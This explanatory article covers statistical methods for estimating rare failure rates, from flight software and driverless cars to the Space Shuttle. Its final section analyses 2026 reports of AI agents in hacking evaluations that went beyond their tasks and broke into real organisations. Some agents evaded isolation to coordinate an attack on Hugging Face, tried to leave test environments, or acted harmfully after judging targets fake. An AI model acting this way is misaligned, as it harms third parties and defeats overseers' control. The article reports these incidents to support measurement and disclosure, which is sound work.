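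A developer can look for this problem by repeating the estimate with different samples of prompts, such as those from another month or in another language. If the results vary by a factor of ten, the statistical error of any one estimate matters little. After release, she can compare the forecast with the failures that occur. If she expected two failures a month and users reported nine genuine ones in a month, she should conclude that her test had left something out, because the chance of nine or more would be about one in 4,000 if the forecast were right.

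## Combining the accident record with other evidence

A new flight-control program has to be safer than any practical test can show, so regulators deciding whether to let it fly also use other evidence, such as how engineers designed it and how well similar programs have worked. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) worked out how much of the confidence in such a system has to come from this other evidence.

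### An even chance of lasting as long again

Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, and we want the chance that it will run for another t hours. If its failure rate is λ, that chance is e^(−λt), but nobody knows λ. To express almost no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give every possible rate the same weight. After the clean run, the probability density of λ is

t₀ e^(−λt₀)

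High rates now have little weight, because a program with a high rate would probably have failed already. Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives the chance R of another t hours without a failure:

R = ∫ t₀ e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, R is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. It has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to be one in a billion, the program would need to have run for about 10 billion hours without a failure, which is close to Butler and Finelli's figure.

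Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, so they also try gamma priors. In their example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing after a 1,000-hour test. One prior that leads to this result gives the program a 45.8% chance before the test, so the test adds about four percentage points. Another gives it a 49.9% chance, so the test adds a tenth of a point. They conclude that anyone who accepts the million-hour figure after such a test must have more or less accepted it before.

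Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a program will never fail, and that otherwise it fails about once every 100 hours. A clean run of 1,000 hours would raise her confidence that it will never fail from 10% to 99.96%, because a faulty program would almost certainly have failed by then. But she would need a good reason to rule out rarer failures. Littlewood and Strigini mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

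Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the test set-up was right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail on at most one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than a similar one 20 years earlier.

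They also corrected other writers, who had often credited them with setting a fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They had never set one, and the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Where a strong belief might come from

Experience with similar systems is an obvious place to start. Suppose a company has written n programs by the same method and all of them met their safety requirements. For someone who started with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next program will also meet its requirement is

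(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If all ten earlier programs succeeded, the estimated chance that the new one will too is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that it falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and there is no agreed way to measure how similar they are. Littlewood and Strigini ask, for example, whether building automatic landing software is similar to building a system that controls the whole aircraft.

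Engineers can also analyse the design and its components, as they do to calculate the risk of a reactor core melt. This works well for pumps and wiring, which have long failure records. But engineers usually assume in these calculations that the design is correct, and software fails because of mistakes in the design. Using separately written versions of a program doesn't solve this, because they tend to fail together on the hardest inputs.

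A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but people and proof-checking tools make mistakes, and the specification may be wrong about the world. For example, even a correct proof that a car brakes for every obstacle its sensors report does not show that the car will brake for obstacles the sensors miss.

A developer may instead improve a trusted design in small steps, but a repair can introduce a new fault. Progress also slows as the easily found faults are fixed. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

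This other evidence can justify more confidence, but it rarely gives a number that anyone could defend. An engineer may say that a proof makes her 99% sure, but she probably has no list of 100 similar proofs of which 99 held up. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such data. Aviation guidelines avoid the problem by calling for good practice instead of a calculated probability of software errors. Under Britain's nuclear guidelines in 1993, assessors could never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed more protection also had to have a separate safety system.

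### The worst prior that fits

An assessor who can't defend a complete prior may still be able to defend part of one, such as a 90% probability that the accident rate is below some bound. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses whichever of them leads to the least favourable conclusion, so the assessor doesn't have to invent the rest of the prior. The method goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

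Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to RAND's question about driverless cars. They ask how many miles without a death would make an assessor 95% sure that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the cars meet an engineering goal of one-hundredth of that rate. Her confidence might come from a simple, thoroughly checked safety monitor that stops the car when the main software fails.

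The worst prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, the highest rate her statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to detect. A much more dangerous car would probably kill someone during the test, so a clean record would soon rule it out.

If the goal is ε (epsilon), the human rate is p and the prior confidence in the goal is θ, the confidence after n miles without a death is

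θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

A fleet at the goal has a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, and a fleet at the human rate has a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior probabilities of the two rates, 0.9 and 0.1, gives about 0.893 and 0.047. The first is 95% of the total, so 69 million miles without a death are enough to make it 95% probable that the fleet is at the goal.

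| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues give the figures for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the others come from the formula. RAND's figure of 275 million miles, calculated without a prior, is close to the one for an assessor who starts with 50% confidence that the goal is met.

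The last row shows the method's weak point, since someone who is already 95% sure needs no road test at all. The conclusion follows mathematically from the stated belief, but the belief itself needs support, and 90% confidence that an untried car is a hundred times safer than human drivers is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed the same checks turned out, after long use, to have no safety faults. They acknowledge that finding enough support for such strong beliefs still needs research.

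The worst prior also depends on the question. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound is usually not the one that gives the highest expected death rate, so an assessor who uses one in place of the other will get an answer that is too optimistic.

### When more clean miles don't help

In this example, no clean record can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal. The assessor has said nothing about rates below one-hundredth of the human rate, so the method has to allow for the rate being exactly one-hundredth. Even a trillion miles without a death would give her no confidence that the rate is as low as one-thousandth of the human rate.

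By the same method, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below one in a million billion miles, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After a death, the worst prior puts the 90% at this floor, because a death would be extremely unlikely in so safe a car and far more likely at the higher rates in the other 10%. With a floor a thousand times higher, the distance would be about 920 million miles, so the result depends heavily on a floor that nobody can measure.

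More miles without a death can even seem to lower confidence when the software changes. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The new version then needs to drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death. If she is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million.

A longer record without a death for the old version reduces that distance at first, but eventually increases it. If the old version had driven 10 billion miles without a death, the formula would require about 260 million miles from the new one, and after 100 billion it would require about 1.2 billion. Even a fleet that met the goal would have about 11 deaths in 100 billion miles, so a record with none suggests that the old version was almost perfect. The worst prior for the assessor's 20% doubt combines an almost perfect old version with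 a new one that is only about as safe as human drivers. This combination fits the old version's record better as the miles without a death accumulate.

Zhao and colleagues call this a "too good to be true" case. It arises because the assessor's two statements don't rule out an unlikely combination, not because the old version's clean miles made the new cars more dangerous. If she has separate grounds for being 90% sure that the new version meets the goal, she can assess it without using the old version's record, and 69 million clean miles will be enough.

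### The chance that there is no fault at all

Software doesn't wear out, so a simple enough program may contain no fault that could ever cause an accident. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of the probability that a program has no such fault. It can be the share of programs of a certain kind that have none, or someone's confidence that one particular program has none. The share could be a basis for the confidence if there were data to estimate it.

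A belief that a program probably has no fault is valuable because it limits the chance of failure over any length of time. If there is an 80% chance that a program has no fault, the chance that it will never fail is at least 80%. With the near-ignorant prior of 1993, the chance of running without a failure falls towards zero as the period gets longer.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, combine this belief with a clean record, again using the worst prior that fits. Suppose there is an even chance that a program has no fault, and that a faulty version would have a chance x of surviving each period of a given length. After one clean period, the chance of a second is

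(0.5 + 0.5x²) / (0.5 + 0.5x)

The lowest value this can take is 83%, when x is about 0.41. The near-ignorant prior gave 50% for the same record.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains their method for cases where a simple safety system backs up a complicated one. The method multiplies the chance that the main system fails on a demand by the chance that the backup has any fault. This avoids the problem of shared failures, because a backup with no fault can't fail on any input. If both chances are one in 1,000, the product is one in a million.

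A misunderstood requirement could still defeat both systems. The chapter adds one in 100,000 for such shared causes, the lowest figure that Britain's nuclear industry lets anyone claim. This brings the total to about 1.1 in 100,000. Shared causes therefore account for nearly all of the remaining risk, though their share of the calculation is based on the least data.

### Two forecasts for the Space Shuttle

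The official inquiry into the 1986 loss of Challenger recorded that managers put the risk of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have expected to lose only one Shuttle in about 270 years of daily launches.

Before Challenger, the flight record could hardly settle the disagreement between engineers and managers over the risk of losing a crew. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing one. The chance of that was 79% if the engineers' estimate was right and almost 100% if the managers' was, so the record favoured the managers' estimate by only about 1.3 to one.

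The loss of the 25th flight changed this. A record of 24 safe flights followed by a disaster was nearly 800 times as probable under the engineers' figure as under the managers'. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure and had given the engineers' figure a 1% chance should then have been almost 90% sure that the engineers were right. Over all 135 missions, the chance of at least two losses, the number that occurred, is 39% under the engineers' figure and less than one in a million under the managers'.

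Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how to allow for the possibility that a forecast is wrong. If the forecast is q, the chance that it holds is c, and the risk is at most h if it doesn't, the risk on the next flight is at most

cq + (1 − c)h

Suppose someone was 90% sure of the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 but thought the risk could be 1 in 100 if they were wrong. She should have put the overall risk at about 1 in 1,000. Her estimate would have been almost the same if the managers' figure had been one in a billion, because nearly all of the risk comes from her 10% doubt. She would have had to be 99.9% sure of the managers' figure for her estimate to be within a factor of two of it.

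A model-based figure therefore shouldn't outweigh even a short accident record without evidence of how far the model can be trusted. The best evidence would be a history of earlier forecasts made in the same way, showing how many were wrong and how badly. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators collect such histories. It would also help to know that the component data came from real flights and that the model covered design mistakes as well as broken parts. Few forecasts for a new kind of vehicle could meet all these conditions, so it seems wise to use them mainly to find weak points in the design.

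Safe flights reduce the doubt only slowly. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 80% sure that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000, which is also the Shuttle managers' figure. She would need about 1,000 missions without an accident before the worst-case risk on the next mission fell to 1 in 10,000. By the same calculation, the worst-case risk after the Shuttle's first 24 flights is about 1 in 290.

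### Releasing a system in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a circular problem. Only large-scale use can show with high confidence that a driverless car is safe enough, but a company has to justify the release before it has that confidence. Companies usually start with a few cars and add more as long as nothing goes wrong.

Bishop and colleagues' 2022 paper gives a rule for how fast to expand. A decision-maker chooses an acceptable chance of an accident in the next stage and estimates how likely it is that the system has no dangerous fault. These two probabilities and the clean record so far determine how long the next stage can be. The table shows how high the second probability must be for a 95% chance of no accident.

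| Length of the next stage, compared with all operation so far | Probability of no fault needed before the first stage |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50% |
| Equally long | 82% |
| 5 times as long | 92% |
| 100 times as long | 95% |

The record adds a great deal when the next stage is short, but almost nothing when that stage is 100 times as long as the record, because the decision-maker then needs to have been about 95% sure from the start.

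In one of the paper's examples, a company is 80% sure that its cars have at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, which is close enough to having no fault over a short trial. The company accepts a 10% chance of an accident in each stage, so each stage can be up to three times as long as all the driving before it. It runs one car for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. After these 13 car-months without an accident, it can run the nine cars for another 39 car-months, or a little over four months. Although each stage carries a 10% risk, the chance of an accident over the whole trial is only slightly above 20%, because the company is 80% sure of its cars.

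A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time. Permission to drive five times the distance already driven then lasts only √6 − 1, or about 1.45, times as long as the fleet has been running. After one clean year, the fleet could continue for about 17 months. After five clean years, it could continue for about 7.2 years, or 5.8 if the company then doubled production.

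The calculation assumes that the chance of an accident per trip stays the same, so neither the cars nor the way people use them can change. That may be true of a self-driving truck in a mine, whose owner has good reason to leave its software alone. Driverless cars on public roads get frequent updates, so for them the method covers only the time between one update and the next. The old record can still count if the developer shows convincingly that the update made the car no less safe. A falling trend in failures isn't enough to show this. Zhao and colleagues point out that failures can fall overall even though some updates increase them, and the latest update may be one of those.

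Changes in driving conditions matter just as much. A summer without accidents in Phoenix would be poor grounds for tripling a fleet in Boston in January. A single test car can't encounter every kind of road and weather that the full fleet will, so the early stages may justify less expansion than the formula suggests.

The calculation also stops working after one accident caused by the software, because the accident proves that the system has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is the right response early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, something is probably wrong. But a large fleet will eventually have accidents even if it is acceptably safe, and by then the company needs a method that can include them in its estimate.

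## Applying the steps to reported AI incidents

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the developers Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had targeted real organisations during tests of the agents' hacking skills. An agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by itself over many steps. Each attempt at a task is called a run. The published accounts include enough counts to try to calculate a rate of incidents, though the rate means something different in each case.

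### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report* covers an evaluation that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond its task and took action against real people or organisations. AISI catalogued 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

The rate per run is 8.2%, with exact 95% limits of 4.0% and 14.6%. These limits come from the binomial distribution because each run either includes such an action or doesn't. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 runs gives 16 actions per 100 runs, but limits that treat the actions as independent events would be too narrow because, according to AISI, they came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

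Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Comparing the models requires the number of runs for each, which AISI gives. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
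| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to do this, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten affected runs about 1.7% of the time. The same test on the 19 actions gives 0.16%, so treating the actions as independent would make the evidence look about ten times stronger than it is.

Even the runs weren't fully independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than ten. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. If six of the nine Mythos 5 runs had only followed up what an earlier run left behind, there would be three independent starts for Mythos 5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol. A split at least that favourable to GPT-5.6 Sol would happen by chance about 39% of the time.

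The conditions were also unlike ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. The 8.2% rate can still help someone decide whether to repeat the evaluation unchanged, since at that rate 20 more runs would have an 82% chance of producing at least one such action.

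Applying the figure to all of AISI's hacking tests would be a mistake, because AISI counted these runs after a security alert drew attention to them. AISI is still auditing earlier evaluations. If those included 2,000 similar runs and the audit found nothing in them, the combined rate would be about 0.5%.

### Six runs out of 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. One incident involved four runs against the same organisation, so six runs were affected in all.

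| Unit counted | Count | Observed rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected runs | 6 | 1 in 23,500 runs | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| Incidents | 3 | 1 in 47,000 runs | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |

The four runs against one organisation shared a cause, because the fictional target in that exercise had the same name as a real website. The limits for incidents are therefore safer to use.

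Neither rate is the chance that Claude will attack a real system when it gets the opportunity. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left some of them connected. Anthropic didn't report in its July disclosure how many of the 141,006 runs had a live connection. If only 600 did, 1% of the connected runs led to a break-in.

For the same reason, AISI's 8.2% doesn't show that its tests were 1,900 times as dangerous as Anthropic's. All of AISI's agents had open internet access, and AISI counted attempts to deceive people as well as attacks on computers.

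Anthropic later found that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of sub-agents. Dividing by all of these gives one affected run per 69 million transcripts, so the apparent rate fell nearly 3,000-fold even though the number of affected runs rose.

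The wider search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Finding no others is encouraging, but finding the four is a weak test of the search. A method that caught only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 20, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search.

In one result from July, only the newest of the three models stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. This gave Anthropic "cautious optimism," although it warned against drawing firm conclusions from isolated cases. Anthropic later reran that model many times from the point where it had stopped, and the model backed away in only about 5.5% of the attempts. The 95% confidence limits for one success in one trial are 2.5% and 100%, so the original observation was consistent with a rate this low.

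### One attack or 700

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages and then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The research institute METR examined the records, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

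Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's report gave no number, but the company called METR's figure accurate. The count of known attackers had therefore grown several hundredfold, though they were all involved in a single attack.

Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58%. If the agents had acted independently, the 95% limits would be only about three percentage points on either side. But the agents gave one another work, so they did not act independently. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had received assignments that led back to a single coordinating agent.

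The 58% is also a share of only the agents that joined the board. It is too high for an agent chosen at random from the launch, since most never joined. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, 3.5% of them attacked Hugging Face, and if it launched 90,000, 0.8% did. But 58% is too low for an agent that was using the board during the attack. METR found that the vast majority of those agents took part, so many of the 500 that didn't attack probably never had the chance.

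Hugging Face should count one attack. OpenAI should also count one when deciding whether to launch a similar batch of agents, because the 700 shared a cause. With only one launch and one attack to go on, the risk of an attack in the next launch could be almost anything.

The precursors are more informative. OpenAI's reset of the shared software store on 6 July erased a message board that agents had used. Other agents set up a new one on 8 July, and about five hours later an agent that didn't know about that board started the main one. Three boards make it hard to dismiss the communication as a fluke. But all three depended on the same shared store, so they are evidence about one design, as the two 737 MAX crashes were.

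METR estimates that an unreleased OpenAI research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Comparing how dangerous the two models are also requires knowing how many agents of each were launched. If the research model made up 95% of the agents launched, then agents from both models were involved at about the same rate.

### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic rebuilt parts of these incidents as simulations and measured how often different models misbehaved. The table shows the share of runs with each kind of event for four of the models.

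| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking task | Attempt to leave the test environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The models' ranking depends on which event is counted. Sonnet 4.6 has the best record in the first column and the worst in the second. If each figure in the first column comes from 150 runs, the 95% confidence limits for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 extend seven or eight points on either side, so the data can't show which of the two has the better record.

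These rates are harder to apply to real use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and Anthropic expects them to be higher than a fixed test would give. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had also treated the systems or people it dealt with as fake, which was correct because the runs were simulated.

Suppose a model classifies its surroundings as fake in a share b of runs, acts harmfully in a share h of those, and never acts harmfully otherwise. Its overall rate of harmful actions is b × h. With b at 40% and h at 80%, the rate in the test is 32%. If the model classifies a real system as fake only once in 1,000 runs, and h is unchanged, its rate in real use is 0.08%, or 400 times lower. A test can also understate the rate in real use if the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

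This calculation assumes that the belief a model writes down determines what it does, which is a poor fit for Mythos 5. Anthropic reran one point in the model's incident with added evidence that the system was real. The share of responses in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. It stopped taking the original route only when told unambiguously that the target was on the public internet. For such a model, the simple formula probably underestimates the risk in real use.

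Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic's analysis of the Mythos 5 incident already includes the newer Mythos 5.1, and attempts to leave the test environment fell from 59% with Mythos 5 to 0% with Mythos 5.1. Pooling the two versions would hide that change, but counting only the new version's runs leaves very little data on rare events. By the rule of three, showing that a new version breaks into real systems in fewer than one run in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs without a break-in, about twice as many as Anthropic first reviewed for all its models. Methods for estimating rare outputs could reduce that number, but only for failures that the altered test can produce.

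### People in crisis and messages about suicide

Rates of harm in ordinary use also depend on the denominator. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For possible signs of suicide risk, its estimates were 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages.

The next table converts these shares into weekly totals. It uses 800 million weekly users and, for messages, the 2.5 billion a day that Liu and colleagues quote. The message totals are rougher because the two numbers may not describe the same week.

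| Possible signs of | People per week | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 560,000 | 1.8 million |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.2 million | 8.8 million |

The Decoder also arrives at 1.2 million people, and notes that OpenAI calls its figures rough estimates and that the categories overlap. Heise's *ChatGPT* treats the 0.15% as a share of conversations and reports 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. But multiplying the share by the number of users gives a number of people, and one person can have many conversations in a week.

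A health service estimating how many people might need help should use the rate per user, while an engineer estimating how often ChatGPT must respond to such a message should use the rate per message. Neither rate can be extended to a year without more data. The yearly total would be 1.2 million people if the same people appeared every week, but about 62 million if they were different people each week.

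The message rate is also low enough for false alarms to matter a great deal. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are difficult to detect and measure. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless messages would produce the 0.01% rate for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases.

These figures don't measure how much harm ChatGPT does or how often it answers badly. People may turn to it because they are already in crisis, so measuring harm would require knowing how they would have fared without it. According to Heise, GPT-5 responded as OpenAI intended in 91% of 1,000 critical test conversations. Those conversations were probably harder than most real ones, so applying the other 9% to 8.8 million messages gives an estimate that is probably too high, about 790,000 bad answers a week.

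OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut by 65% the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. With millions of messages a week, the difference between those two results is large.

### Yearly totals in incident databases

AI incident databases are public lists of reported harms and failures, compiled largely from news stories. A rising yearly total is easy to mistake for a rising risk. The number of reports in a year is roughly

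reports = use × incidents per use × share reported

and the database records only the left-hand side.

If an incident database receives 200 reports one year and 300 the next, the risk per use may have risen or fallen, depending on how use and reporting changed. If people used AI systems three times as much and reported the same share of incidents, the risk per use halved. If use stayed the same but the share reported rose from 10% to 20%, incidents fell from 2,000 to 1,500. If neither use nor the share reported changed, the risk rose by half.

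The 2026 disclosures show how quickly reporting can change. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the end of July it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins. A database that files incidents by disclosure date would show a sudden rise that summer, although one of Anthropic's incidents happened in January. Near-miss reports at American mines rose similarly after a fatal accident.

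The choice of unit can change the total even more. Counting every action at AISI, every affected run at Anthropic and every agent that attacked Hugging Face gives 726 events. Counting Anthropic's incidents as four and each of the other two cases as one gives six. An editor could defend either choice but would have to use the same one every year.

### What developers would need to publish

Each of the three disclosures included some of the figures needed for a rate.

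| Figure | AISI | Anthropic's July disclosure | METR on OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total runs | 122 | 141,006 | Tens of thousands |
| Runs for each model | Given for two of seven | Not given | Only each model's share of the agents involved |
| Affected runs | 10 | 6 | About 700 |
| Links between them | Later agents reused accounts | Four runs had the same target | Agents assigned one another work |

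For tests, a developer would need to publish the number of runs for each version of a model, with separate totals for runs with internet access, runs with safeguards switched off and runs on tasks that had no permitted solution. It would also need to define the event in writing, and should group the affected runs by cause. For public use, outsiders would need the number of users, messages and hours of agent activity for each version, along with the incidents found.

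They would also need to know what share of runs the developer searched for incidents, how often the search flagged harmless runs, and how many deliberately planted incidents it caught. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. Otherwise, a developer could call an incident the first of its kind only because nobody had searched the earlier runs.

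As with crash rates, developers should publish these figures on fixed dates, including after periods with no incidents. Companies may object that exact totals reveal commercial secrets, and OpenAI withheld some quantities from METR's report for similar reasons. Rounded totals would often be enough. If OpenAI had said only that it launched about 30,000 agents, outsiders could have calculated that roughly 2% of them attacked Hugging Face.
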